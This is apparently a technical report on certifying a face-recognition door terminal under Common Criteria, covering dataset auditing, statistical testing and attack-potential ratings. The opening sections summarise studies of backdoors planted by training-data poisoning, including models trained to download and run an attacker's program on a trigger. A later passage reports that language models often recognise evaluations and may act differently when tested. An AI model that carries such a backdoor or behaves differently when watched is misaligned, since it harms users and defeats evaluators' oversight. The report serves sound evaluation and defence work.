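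Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a language model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a more harmful behaviour, in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights trained to operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents taught the models to download and run an attacker's program whenever a file path contained a particular company's name. Poison made up 0.1% of the original training data, and all later training used clean data. The largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

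This attack needed far more than 250 documents, probably about half a million. With 2,500 documents and a rare character string as the trigger, the success rate was only 1.4%, measured in a single training run. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. The model never learned a hidden misuse of tools from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but commonly did from about 1,000. The number an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour. Within one kind of behaviour, both Souly and colleagues and *SilentCall* found that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

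Ordinary quality checks did not detect the attacks in these experiments. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean model scored 58.3%. In *SilentCall*, the error that developers monitor during training did not show whether a backdoor had formed.

All of these experiments used language models, and the numbers for a face network could be quite different. A terminal maker who photographs paid volunteers also gives outsiders fewer opportunities to plant data than one who collects faces from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training dataset, and finds that quality filters do not stop such comments. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is feasible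 with automated posting.

### Auditing a dataset by sampling

If $m$ of $N$ items are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ items contains at least one of them with a probability of about

$1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{m}{N}\right)^n$

Suppose 250 of the million images in the terminal's training data are poisoned. A sample of 1,000 images would have only a 22% chance of including a poisoned one. To raise that chance to 95%, the evaluator would need to check about 12,000 images, which would be tedious but possible, taking 17 hours at five seconds each. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, the evaluator would need to read about 1.9 million documents, assuming that clean and poisoned ones are equally long. At one minute per document, that would take three and a half years without a break. The required sample grows in proportion to the dataset because the number of poisoned examples an attacker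 needs hardly changes with the dataset's size.

These figures also hold only if the evaluator recognises a poisoned item on sight. An image of a man with a sticker on his coat looks normal, and the wrong label is only noticeable next to other images with the same label. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents looked like routine notes about a software change. Poisoned items are also hard to detect with automatic filters, which would have to be nearly perfect, because a filter that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would still leave 250.

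CCMB intends sampling in this class to check whether the developer operates the configuration management system correctly, not to find a single bad file. This works for datasets as well. An evaluator could pick 50 images and ask where each came from, who labelled it and who approved it. If the developer cannot answer for several of them, the records are unreliable. Auditing sources may also be more productive than auditing images, because a million images might come from a dozen collections, and an evaluator can find out who was able to add to each collection.

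### Base models from another company

The terminal maker may, like many developers, download a base model that someone else trained on a much larger dataset and fine-tune it on its own images. The maker then has a weights file, a licence and perhaps a short description, and its own records begin on the day of the download. From EAL2 upwards, the configuration list has to name the developer of each security-relevant item, so it includes the base model's supplier, but it does not show how the supplier trained the model.

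Good records of the fine-tuning cannot make up for this. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened one of their backdoors, so some may fade, but a developer cannot rely on that.

The supplier could give its training records to the laboratory in confidence, as some component makers do with design documents. If the supplier refuses or never kept any, the terminal maker could train its own network, which is realistic for a network with 25 million weights but not for a large language model. Otherwise, the terminal maker can redesign the product so that no security claim depends on the model, or do without the records and rely on tests.

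### Signatures, bills of materials and site audits

A supplier that wants to help its customers through an evaluation can offer several kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in effort:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | the file comes from the supplier, and nobody has changed it since | how the supplier trained the model |
| Bill of materials | which datasets and earlier models the supplier declares | whether the declaration is true and complete |
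| Site audit | how the supplier controls data and access today | how it did so when it trained this model |
| Exact repetition of the training | the declared data, code and settings produced this file | whether the declared data contain poison |

To sign the weights, the supplier computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key. CCMB mentions checksums and signatures as ways to detect tampering during delivery, and says the protection should match the strength of the attackers the product claims to resist. Signing takes almost no effort, so a supplier willing to publish a hash has little reason not to sign the weights.

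A software bill of materials lists a product's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI systems. These add to the general elements for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July. The AI elements fall into seven clusters: the bill itself, the system, its models, their datasets, the infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. For each model, the bill includes a hash of the weights and the name of any earlier model it builds on. For each dataset, it includes a hash, the origin, the collection method and the labelling steps. The bill's author signs it, so a buyer can verify the signature and then check the weights against the hash.

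Such a bill would be most useful after an incident. If researchers found poisoned data in a widely used collection of face images, a terminal maker could check whether its base model had used that collection. The bill is weaker as evidence for an evaluation, because the elements are voluntary, the author may enter "unknown" for a hash, and the description of the training can be just a link. The minimum elements do not include random seeds, checkpoints or the hardware used for training, so a laboratory could not repeat the training from the bill alone. The G7 group considers a bill insufficient without other security tools.

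In a site audit, the evaluator visits the supplier, examines records of how people created, changed and deleted items, and interviews staff. This can reveal that staff don't follow a written procedure, which is hard to discover from documents. For complicated products at the highest levels, CCMB suggests that the evaluator watch the production and compare the resulting copy with the samples used for testing. A training run may last weeks, but the evaluator could watch the supplier repeat the part between two checkpoints. Few suppliers of free models would agree to a visit for one small customer. A visit would be easier to justify if several evaluations could share the result, and ICCC's 2026 programme included a talk on reusing ALC evidence and evaluating sites.

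### Training records and the network's behaviour

If the terminal maker provides all of this evidence, the evaluator knows which images, code and seeds produced the weights, and that the terminal contains exactly those weights. The evaluator still doesn't know whether a stranger has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in.

Evidence about the build process is valuable for ordinary software because it connects the finished program to source code that an evaluator can read, but for the face network it only connects the weights to a million images.

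The records can still make behavioural tests more informative. If they show that the developer trained on very few images of people over 70, the evaluator knows to include older people in the test. They can also show whether the people in the test supplied training images, which BIO-iTC's performance report for phones leaves open. Comparing file hashes would find only identical images, so the developer would also need to record who appears in each training image.

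## Testing a learned function

The weights and training records do not show how often the door terminal admits a stranger, so someone has to measure it. Class ATE (Tests) covers such measurements, and most of its work units apply to a learned function unchanged. However, passing a test shows much less about a network than about ordinary code.

### Requirements of class ATE

The class has four main families. ATE_FUN concerns the developer's test documents, ATE_COV how many interfaces the tests reach, ATE_DPT how far they reach into the design, and ATE_IND the evaluator's own tests. Common Criteria Part 5 combines them as follows:

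| Level | Developer's tests | Evaluator's tests |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | none required | own tests of selected interfaces |
| EAL2 | some of the interfaces | a repeated sample of the developer's tests, plus own tests |
| EAL3 and EAL4 | every interface and subsystem | as at EAL2 |
| EAL5 | every interface, subsystem and module | as at EAL2 |
| EAL6 | as at EAL5, with every interface tested completely and the order of tests justified | as at EAL2 |
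| EAL7 | also whether the product works as its source code specifies | all of the developer's tests, plus own tests |

The developer submits a test plan, the expected results and the actual results, and the actual results must match the expected ones. According to CCMB, evaluators choosing their own tests should favour innovative or unusual features that appear prominently in marketing material. On the door terminal, that would be the face function. Evaluators must also describe each test precisely enough that a colleague who repeats it gets an identical overall result.

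From EAL5, the tests have to cover the interface of the module that contains the face network. A tester can feed in an image, but nobody can say in advance what the 512 output numbers should be. If the developer ran the network once and recorded its output as the expected result, a second run would show only that the network is repeatable. A more useful expected result would be a relation, for example that two images of the same person have a similarity above the limit.

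If a test is impractical, CCMB lets the developer and evaluator inspect the source code instead. This alternative is not available for the face network, because inspecting the weights would not reveal the expected behaviour.

### What one passed test shows

Even at EAL6, a developer does not have to test every possible input. In CCMB's example, a two-byte parameter gives the length of other data, so it can have 65,536 values. The developer tests a few typical lengths and special cases such as zero and the maximum. Other values need testing only if the product should behave in a qualitatively different way for them.

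As with the PIN lockout, an evaluator can confirm from the source code that the program treats most lengths alike.

The face network makes only two decisions, match and no match, but no one can list the groups of images that it treats alike. Suppose the similarity limit is 0.60 and a stranger scores 0.31. The terminal correctly rejects the stranger, and would probably reject another image of the same person in the same light. The evaluator can infer little from this about the stranger's brother, who might score 0.63 and be wrongly accepted. No set of typical faces can represent all the others, so the evaluator has to test many people and draw a statistical conclusion.

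### Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the terminal's true false acceptance rate is $p$ and the laboratory makes $n$ independent trials, each with a different stranger. The probability of seeing no false acceptance is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \dfrac{3}{n}$

To bound the error rate at 1 in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 trials without an error, as in BIO-iTC's fingerprint example. This assumes a one-sided 95% interval, and the ST should state this. A two-sided 95% interval requires about 36,900 error-free trials.

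A single false acceptance does not disprove the claim, but the laboratory then needs more trials to support it. The last column below shows how often a good terminal, with an actual false acceptance rate of 1 in 50,000, would pass each test.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the good terminal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 93% |

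With 30,000 trials, a terminal five times better than its claim would still fail almost half the time. If two laboratories each tested it on different people, they would reach opposite verdicts about half the time, even if neither made a mistake. CCMB, however, expects identical overall results. The laboratories could avoid the conflict by using the same stored images, but any chance peculiarities of that collection would then affect both results.

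The laboratory must choose the row before the test. Suppose it plans 30,000 trials, sees one error and extends the test to 47,400. A terminal with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (December 2025), likewise requires the developer to set and justify thresholds in advance.

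The limit of 5% for false rejections is much easier to test. With no errors, 59 independent trials are enough.

### Repeated images of the same people

A laboratory is unlikely to invite 30,000 strangers. It could invite 300 and test each of them in front of the camera 100 times, but these trials would not be independent, because someone who resembles an employee may get in repeatedly and someone who doesn't will probably fail every time.

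Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). With 300 people and 100 trials each, a test without errors supports the following bounds:

| $\rho$ | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on false acceptances |
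|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | about 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 590 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

The laboratory cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test without errors, because every person has the same result. A cautious evaluator would therefore count people instead of trials. An error-free test of 300 people supports only an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the error rate. The rules for phones are more lenient and accept comparisons between every pair of test subjects.

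The list of enrolled employees causes a similar problem. If the laboratory tests every stranger against the same 200 employees, the result depends on who those employees are. One employee whose stored numbers resemble those of many people could cause most of the errors at one office and none at another. The laboratory should therefore repeat the test with several lists.

Stored images make it practical to test the network on 30,000 people. The laboratory can feed the images directly into the network and use a smaller group of visitors to check that the terminal's own camera gives similar scores. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023), a procedure from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also recommends checking that a model performs the same in isolation as in the complete system.

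### Who holds the test images

The laboratory should choose the test images and keep them secret from the developer. Under a similar CCMB rule, the developer should not learn the exact composition of evidence samples in advance. Smith and colleagues want the assessment team to be independent of the developers. They rate access to the training and evaluation data as "critical" for measuring performance, and documentation as only useful.

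The team needs the training data mainly to check whether any test subjects appear in it. Suppose the network wrongly accepts 1 in 5,000 new people, twice the permitted rate, but almost never makes a mistake with people in the training data. In 30,000 trials with new people, the laboratory should expect six errors, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%. If nine in ten test subjects also appear in the training data, the expected number of errors falls to 0.6, and the chance of seeing none rises to 55%.

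The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 calls for testers to keep the content of the two sets independent as far as reasonably practical. For a face network, that means no person should appear in both sets, even in different photographs.

A secret collection also loses its value with use. If a developer submits 20 different networks, each with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The laboratory should therefore limit the number of attempts or use new people each time.

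When an evaluator reports a bug in the PIN function, the programmer corrects the faulty line, which fixes every input it affected. But if the evaluator hands over images of five wrongly accepted strangers, the developer can train the network to reject those five and change little else. CCMB requires a completely new sample after a systematic error, but allows the evaluator to keep the old one after a properly explained sporadic error. For a network, the evaluator should probably take a new sample in both cases, since even a small repair changes weights that affect every face.

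### Conditions of use

CCMB tells evaluators that a sample should be representative and not random. This suits design documents, where an evaluator wants to see something from every development site. But a confidence bound requires a random selection from a defined population, such as adults who visit offices in one country. The laboratory can meet both requirements by dividing the population into groups and selecting people at random within each.

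An average over all groups or conditions can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one attempt in ten takes place in dim light, where the terminal admits 1 stranger in 2,000, while in brighter light it admits 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 17,000, which meets the limit, but the rate in dim light is five times the limit. The requirement in the ST applies under all stated conditions, so an evaluator could reasonably insist on a separate result for dim light. With three levels of light and three distances, a separate result for each combination would take nine times as many trials.

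Smith and colleagues also recommend separate figures for groups of people that matter for the intended use or may be under-represented in the data. ISO/IEC asks for tests of meaningful combinations of conditions, whose number grows quickly. Three levels of light, three distances, four age groups, and faces with and without glasses make 72 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* reduces this number by covering every pair of values, such as dim light with glasses, at least once. Here 12 combinations are enough, though they could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

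ISO/IEC recommends statistical tests whenever a developer changes a network's arithmetic for new hardware, so the laboratory should test the network with the weights rounded for the terminal's chip.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. The measure is almost useless for the face network, because processing a single image runs nearly every line of the inference code.

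Researchers have therefore proposed measures based on neuron outputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen value in at least one test. A finer version divides each neuron's usual output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. "Surprise adequacy" measures how much a test image's neuron outputs differ from those for the training images. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), lists these among its criteria for deciding whether a set of tests is adequate.

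Tests with full coverage can still miss a fault, as the toy network that compares the brightness of two cheeks shows. A face lit from the left activates $h_1$ and a face lit from the right activates $h_2$, so two tests activate every neuron, and the network passes both. But if someone holds up a print with a shadow across one half, with cheek values of 0.7 and 0.3, then $y$ is 0.4 and the terminal accepts the print as a real face.

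Experiments on larger networks gave similar results. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) summarise their result in the title of their paper, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, which ETSI cites. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to raise neuron coverage, and these tests found fewer faults and looked less natural. An evaluator could still use low coverage as a hint that the test images are too similar, but should not accept high coverage as evidence for an error rate.

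### Metamorphic and differential tests

Judging a test result requires knowing the correct answer, which ETSI calls the test oracle problem. The problem is mild for face recognition, because the laboratory knows who is standing in front of the camera, but labels for a large collection of images are expensive and sometimes wrong. Two methods work without labels, and both also appear in ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025).

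In metamorphic testing, the tester relies on a known relation between the outputs for different inputs. ETSI's example is the sine function, where $\sin x = \sin(x + 2\pi)$ must hold even if the tester does not know the value of either side. For the door terminal, a tester could require the following:

- A slightly brighter copy of an image leads to the same decision.
- The order in which employees enrolled makes no difference.
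- Removing an employee from the list never causes the terminal to accept a stranger it had rejected.

The evaluator can confirm the last two relations by reading the comparison code, but only tests can check the first. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes a tool for such tests, built by the French research programme Confiance.ai, that can simulate a vibrating camera, poor focus or broken pixels. The main weakness of these relations is that a terminal that admits everybody satisfies all three.

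In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to two systems and checks where their outputs differ. A laboratory could run 100,000 unlabelled images through the terminal's network and a competitor's, and check only the few hundred on which their decisions differ. This saves a lot of labelling but misses every error that the two networks share. Shared errors are likely because, according to ETSI, adversarial examples often transfer between models with different architectures and training data. The method is better suited to comparing the original network with the rounded version on the chip.

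### Methods in the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3

The draft standard describes several ways to measure robustness, which here means maintaining performance when conditions change. The simplest is to compare error rates under normal and difficult conditions. If the terminal wrongly rejects 2% of employees in good light and 6% in dim light, the difference is four percentage points, and the developer compares this with the threshold. A terminal that rejects 30% in good light and 31% in dim light would do better by this measure, so an evaluator also needs a limit on the error rates.

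Awadid and Robert describe a similar procedure. The tester applies a disturbance of a stated strength and compares the change in behaviour with the largest permitted change. If the change is slightly too large, the tester may weaken the disturbance until the model passes. This helps find out what a model can tolerate. In an evaluation, however, a terminal that passes only above 150 lux has failed a claim that starts at 100 lux, and the developer would have to change the ST.

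Other methods estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer trials. In multi-level splitting, the tester approaches the failure in stages. Suppose one in ten random disturbances of a stranger's image raises the similarity above 0.3, one in ten of those raises it above 0.4, and the same holds for 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of exceeding 0.6 is then

$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$

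The tester can estimate each factor from a few hundred images, instead of waiting for an event that occurs once in 10,000 tries. To do so, the tester must generate new disturbances that exceed the previous level. A laboratory can do this for camera noise, but it cannot generate new real visitors in the same way.

ISO/IEC acknowledges that these methods are not "sound", meaning that they do not give the guarantees of a formal proof, but they can explore a much wider range of inputs and find counterexamples. One of the methods estimates the smallest disturbance that changes a decision, and another measures the curvature of the network's output. The draft recommends these two only for comparing networks, so an evaluator could not use either on its own to decide whether a terminal passes.

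### Language models

A language model's output is usually partly random, so testing a request once shows little even about that request. Suppose the terminal's assistant turns "let Dana in until Friday" into a wrong command 1% of the time. A tester who tries the request once has a 99% chance of seeing a correct command. If the tester tries it 59 times without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 5% at 95% confidence, for that wording only.

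The developer can make the software always choose the most probable word. This removes most of the randomness, though rounding differences between processors may still change an occasional answer. The evaluator should test the setting that customers will use. The formula for repeated images also applies, with requests in place of people, so testing many different requests is usually more informative than repeating a few many times.

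Metamorphic tests can show how sensitive the assistant is to wording. If an administrator writes "Dana can come in through Friday" or misspells the name, the command should stay the same. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 gives two examples for text: swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and adding a random web address to the end of a message. But a tester can try only a small share of possible wordings, and people who write test requests for a laboratory may be more careful than busy administrators.

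A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. ETSI warns testers to check that a system's designers have not built it to recognise test inputs and bypass its normal operation. In ordinary software, an evaluator could search for code that does this. But a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use through its training data, without any programmer intending it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation at random, it rates the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

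A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it. If it does behave differently, more trials will not help, because all of them measure the wrong behaviour. The laboratory could reduce the risk by using requests recorded in real offices, with permission, and by comparing the error rate in the test with the rate in a trial installation. A face network could have a cruder form of the same problem if every test image had the laboratory's white wall in the background.

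### Average error rates and chosen inputs

As with masks, an average error rate does not limit what an attacker can achieve with a chosen input. Suppose glasses with a certain pattern always open the door, and one visitor in 100,000 happens to wear them. An intruder who knows the pattern can get in every time. The visitors who wear it by chance add only 0.00001 to the false acceptance rate, so the terminal can still meet its limit of 1 in 10,000. A test with 30,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one of these visitors.

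An intruder can also exploit the terminal's ordinary errors by sending an accomplice whom it mistakes for an employee. With a copy of the terminal's software, the employees' photographs and pictures of 10,000 possible accomplices, the intruder could search for such a person in private. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding at least one is about 63%, and that person can then walk up to the real terminal.

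The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a separate measure for adversarial examples. The tester runs known attack programs with a fixed limit on how much they may change each input, and counts how often the network makes a mistake. The result is again an error rate, and a better attack program can raise it without any change to the network.

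## Vulnerability analysis and the rating of attacks on models

A low error rate on ordinary faces gives little protection against an intruder who brings a specially designed pattern. In vulnerability assessment (class AVA), the evaluator judges whether the product resists such attackers up to a stated attack potential, which is the methodology's measure, in points, of an attack's strength.

### The five components of AVA_VAN

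The main family in this class, AVA_VAN, has five components:

| Component | Used at | Where the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | EAL1 | public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | EAL2 and EAL3 | also the ST, manuals, interfaces, design and security architecture | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 | also a selected part of the source code | Enhanced-Basic |
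| AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 | all of this evidence, by a method fixed in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | EAL6 and EAL7 | as for AVA_VAN.4 | High |

The evaluator starts with public sources such as security mailing lists and research papers. At the two lowest components, CCMB wants the search to focus on the specific product. From AVA_VAN.3, the search covers the technologies used to build the product, and the sources include conference papers and university theses. At EAL2, an evaluator who searches for the door terminal by name may find nothing, even if researchers have published dozens of attacks on similar face networks. At EAL4, the evaluator would have to look for those attacks.

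From AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator also studies the developer's documents and forms hypotheses about what could go wrong. CCMB lists five general types of attack to consider. For the door terminal, they could lead to these hypotheses:

- Bypassing: a command on the administrator's port opens the door without a face or a PIN.
- Tampering: someone replaces the weights file or lowers the similarity limit.
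- Direct attack: someone guesses PINs, or finds a pattern that the network mistakes for an employee.
- Monitoring: the terminal's power consumption reveals whether a PIN was wrong.
- Misuse: the manual lets an administrator choose a similarity limit that admits almost everyone.

CCMB uses the term "direct attack" for tests of probabilistic mechanisms, such as passwords. Face matching fits that description, although none of CCMB's examples involves a trained network.

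An evaluator can get hypotheses from reading source code, such as the power-cut attack on the PIN counter, but not from reading the weights. The weights are still useful because the evaluator can run attack programs directly on the network and see how close each attempt comes to the limit. At AVA_VAN.4 and above, CCMB does not allow the evaluator to examine only a subset of the evidence, so the evaluator would need software to examine 25 million weights.

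The evaluator then tests the most promising hypotheses and documents each test so that a colleague could repeat it and get an equivalent result. The evaluator need not test attacks that are clearly beyond the stated attacker's ability. If the evaluator finds a weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit, the product can still pass, and the evaluator records the weakness as a "residual vulnerability" in the confidential report.

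### Calculating the attack potential

If it is unclear whether an attacker of the stated strength could carry out an attack, the evaluator adds up points for five factors. The values come from CCMB's methodology of 2022:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
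| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access) | unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time includes the time taken to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. "Restricted" knowledge is information that the developer shares with other companies under a confidentiality agreement. "Sensitive" knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. Access is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day with the product and fewer than ten samples of it, and "moderate" if the attacker needs less than a month and fewer than 100 samples.

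The total determines which components the product fails if the attack succeeds:

| Total | Attack potential required | Components the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | all five |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | none |

A product fails if even one successful attack scores too few points. CCMB also notes that one vulnerability can make another easier to exploit, so several weaknesses that look harmless separately may deserve a lower rating together.

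In CCMB's worked example, users choose a code of four to six different digits. In the worst case there are 5,026 possible codes, and a locking feature limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. Since a layman can do this with public knowledge and standard equipment, CCMB gives the attack 1 point, and the product fails. The door terminal's lock is much stronger because it lasts until an administrator resets it, so an attacker gets only five guesses among 10,000 PINs, a 0.05% chance of success.

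CCMB acknowledges that its values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Evaluators can choose values between those in the table, and a certification body can prescribe a different method. The annex with the table was informative in CCMB's 2022 text, but ISO/IEC made the corresponding annex normative in the May 2026 edition, so its content is now part of the requirements.

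### Two attacks on the door terminal

Suppose an intruder wears a printed pattern that makes a face-recognition terminal mistake them for an employee. In the first attack, the intruder designs the pattern using a freely available face network as a substitute for the terminal's own. In the second, the intruder needs the terminal's secret weights to design a working pattern. The points are illustrative, and in a real evaluation a laboratory would first have to establish that each attack succeeds.

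| Factor | Pattern from a public substitute | Pattern from the secret weights | The same, after the weights leak | The same, after the leak and with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **6** | **25** | **18** | **11** |
| Attack potential | Basic | Beyond High | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
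| Highest level the terminal could reach | none | EAL7 | EAL4 | EAL3 |

A proficient person needs up to two weeks to make the pattern from the public substitute, using an ordinary computer and printer. This attack scores 6 points, so the terminal fails even EAL1. Making the pattern from the secret weights takes an expert up to a month and requires specialised equipment, several visits to the terminal and a file that only one of the developer's teams can open. That attack would not prevent certification at any level, because it scores 25 points.

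If somebody publishes the weights, the attack loses its 7 points for knowledge, and the terminal would fail at EAL5 even though it has not changed. If a program then does most of the expert's work within a day, the points for time fall from 4 to 0 and those for expertise from 6 to 3. The total is then 11, which is too low for EAL4.

The 7 points for secret weights are also questionable before any leak, because every terminal contains a copy of the file. An intruder who buys a terminal and reads its memory chip doesn't need access to the developer's offices. CCMB tells evaluators that the factors can substitute for one another and that the less demanding combination counts. If a proficient person with specialised equipment can read the chip in a week, the attack rates far below 25 points. The developer can claim the 7 points only if the chip resists such attempts. An attacker who copies a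 network's weights has everything needed to run attack programs, whereas one who copies ordinary software from the chip still lacks the source code.

The rating for access is also uncertain, because an intruder who practises on a purchased terminal may need only a few minutes at the real door. If an evaluator gave access 1 point instead of 4, the total would fall from 25 to 22, and the terminal would fail at EAL6 and EAL7.

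### Attacks that transfer between models

The European standards institute ETSI notes that patterns designed on one network often work on others. Keeping the weights secret is therefore less valuable than one would expect from the points. Even if the developer protects the weights perfectly and the 25-point attack stays at 25 points, the verdict still depends on the 6-point attack, which does not use the weights.

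A laboratory cannot easily show that no pattern will transfer. The evaluator has to choose public networks as substitutes, and another laboratory might choose different ones. Even if neither finds a working pattern, somebody may later publish a network that matches the terminal's more closely. For a flaw in ordinary code, the evaluator studies the product that the attacker will face, but the result of a transferred attack also depends on every other face network the attacker can download.

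Suppose only one pattern in ten transfers to the terminal. An intruder who designs 30 patterns has a chance of

$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$

that at least one works, if the patterns succeed independently. Since a program can design all 30 and the intruder can try them on a purchased terminal, the additional effort may not change the points at all.

### Attacks that succeed only sometimes

The points in CCMB's table measure the effort an attack takes, and the table has no entry for the attack's probability of success. CCMB leaves "reliance on unlikely chance occurrences" out of the basic model, but lets the evaluator use it to justify a different rating.

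In the digit code example, CCMB converts the probability of success into the average time an attacker needs. An evaluator could do the same for a pattern that opens the door in 5% of attempts. The attacker would need 20 attempts on average, which take one minute at three seconds each, so the rating stays the same as for a pattern that always works.

The conversion fails if the terminal limits the number of attempts. With five attempts, the attacker's chance is $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$, and more time doesn't improve it. Most evaluators would probably fail a terminal that admits an intruder almost a quarter of the time, and accept one where the chance is 0.05%, the same as for guessing a PIN. The methodology gives no limit between these two figures. BIO-iTC has set limits of 7% and 15% for fake faces and fingerprints on phones, and a protection profile for door terminals could also set limits.

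Attempts by the same intruder are not independent either, because a pattern may work almost every time for one wearer and never for another. An evaluator who tries it on two colleagues might therefore see no success and conclude that the attack doesn't work. Even with independent attempts, a pattern with a 30% success rate has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. CCMB expects a repeated penetration test to give an identical overall result, so the test documentation would have to specify the number of wearers, the number of attempts and the attack success rate at which the product fails.

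### Defences and adaptive attackers

A developer whose terminal fails because of a printed pattern might add a detector that rejects faces with unusual patterns. If the evaluator then reruns the published attacks and the detector stops them all, the result is only weak evidence of security, because the people who designed those attacks did not know about the detector. An adaptive attacker looks for a pattern that fools both the face network and the detector. Researchers have broken many published defences this way, including some that had performed well in their inventors' tests.

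The methodology already requires evaluators to devise their own tests, so adaptive attacks are within its scope. The practical limit is time, because the points distinguish attacks that take one month from those that take six, while a whole evaluation at a low assurance level should take only a few months. CCMB therefore allows evaluators to estimate the effort in many cases without completing the attack. For smart cards, laboratories can base their estimates on long experience with similar chips. For a new defence around a face network, an evaluator who has tried for two weeks without success knows only that the attack would take that evaluator more than two weeks.

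### Flaws that no patch removes

The developer can retrain the face network to reject the pattern that succeeded, but this may change little else, as with wrongly accepted strangers. The attacker can run the same program on the new network and may find another pattern with almost the same effort.

The evaluator cannot classify the weakness as residual at 6 points, because a residual vulnerability must be one that the stated attacker cannot exploit. The developer therefore has to make the attack harder, rely on the environment or give up the claim. For instance, adding a thermal camera would force the attacker to fool two sensors. If this raised the time to 4 points, the expertise to 6 and the equipment to 4, with 1 point for access, the total would be 15, enough for EAL4. The estimate would hold until someone published an easier way to fool both sensors.

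A receptionist who watches the door could make the attack infeasible without any change to the product, since CCMB lets evaluators take the environment into account. The certificate would then apply only to offices with a receptionist. Requiring a PIN as well as a face is more dependable, because the pattern alone would no longer open the door.

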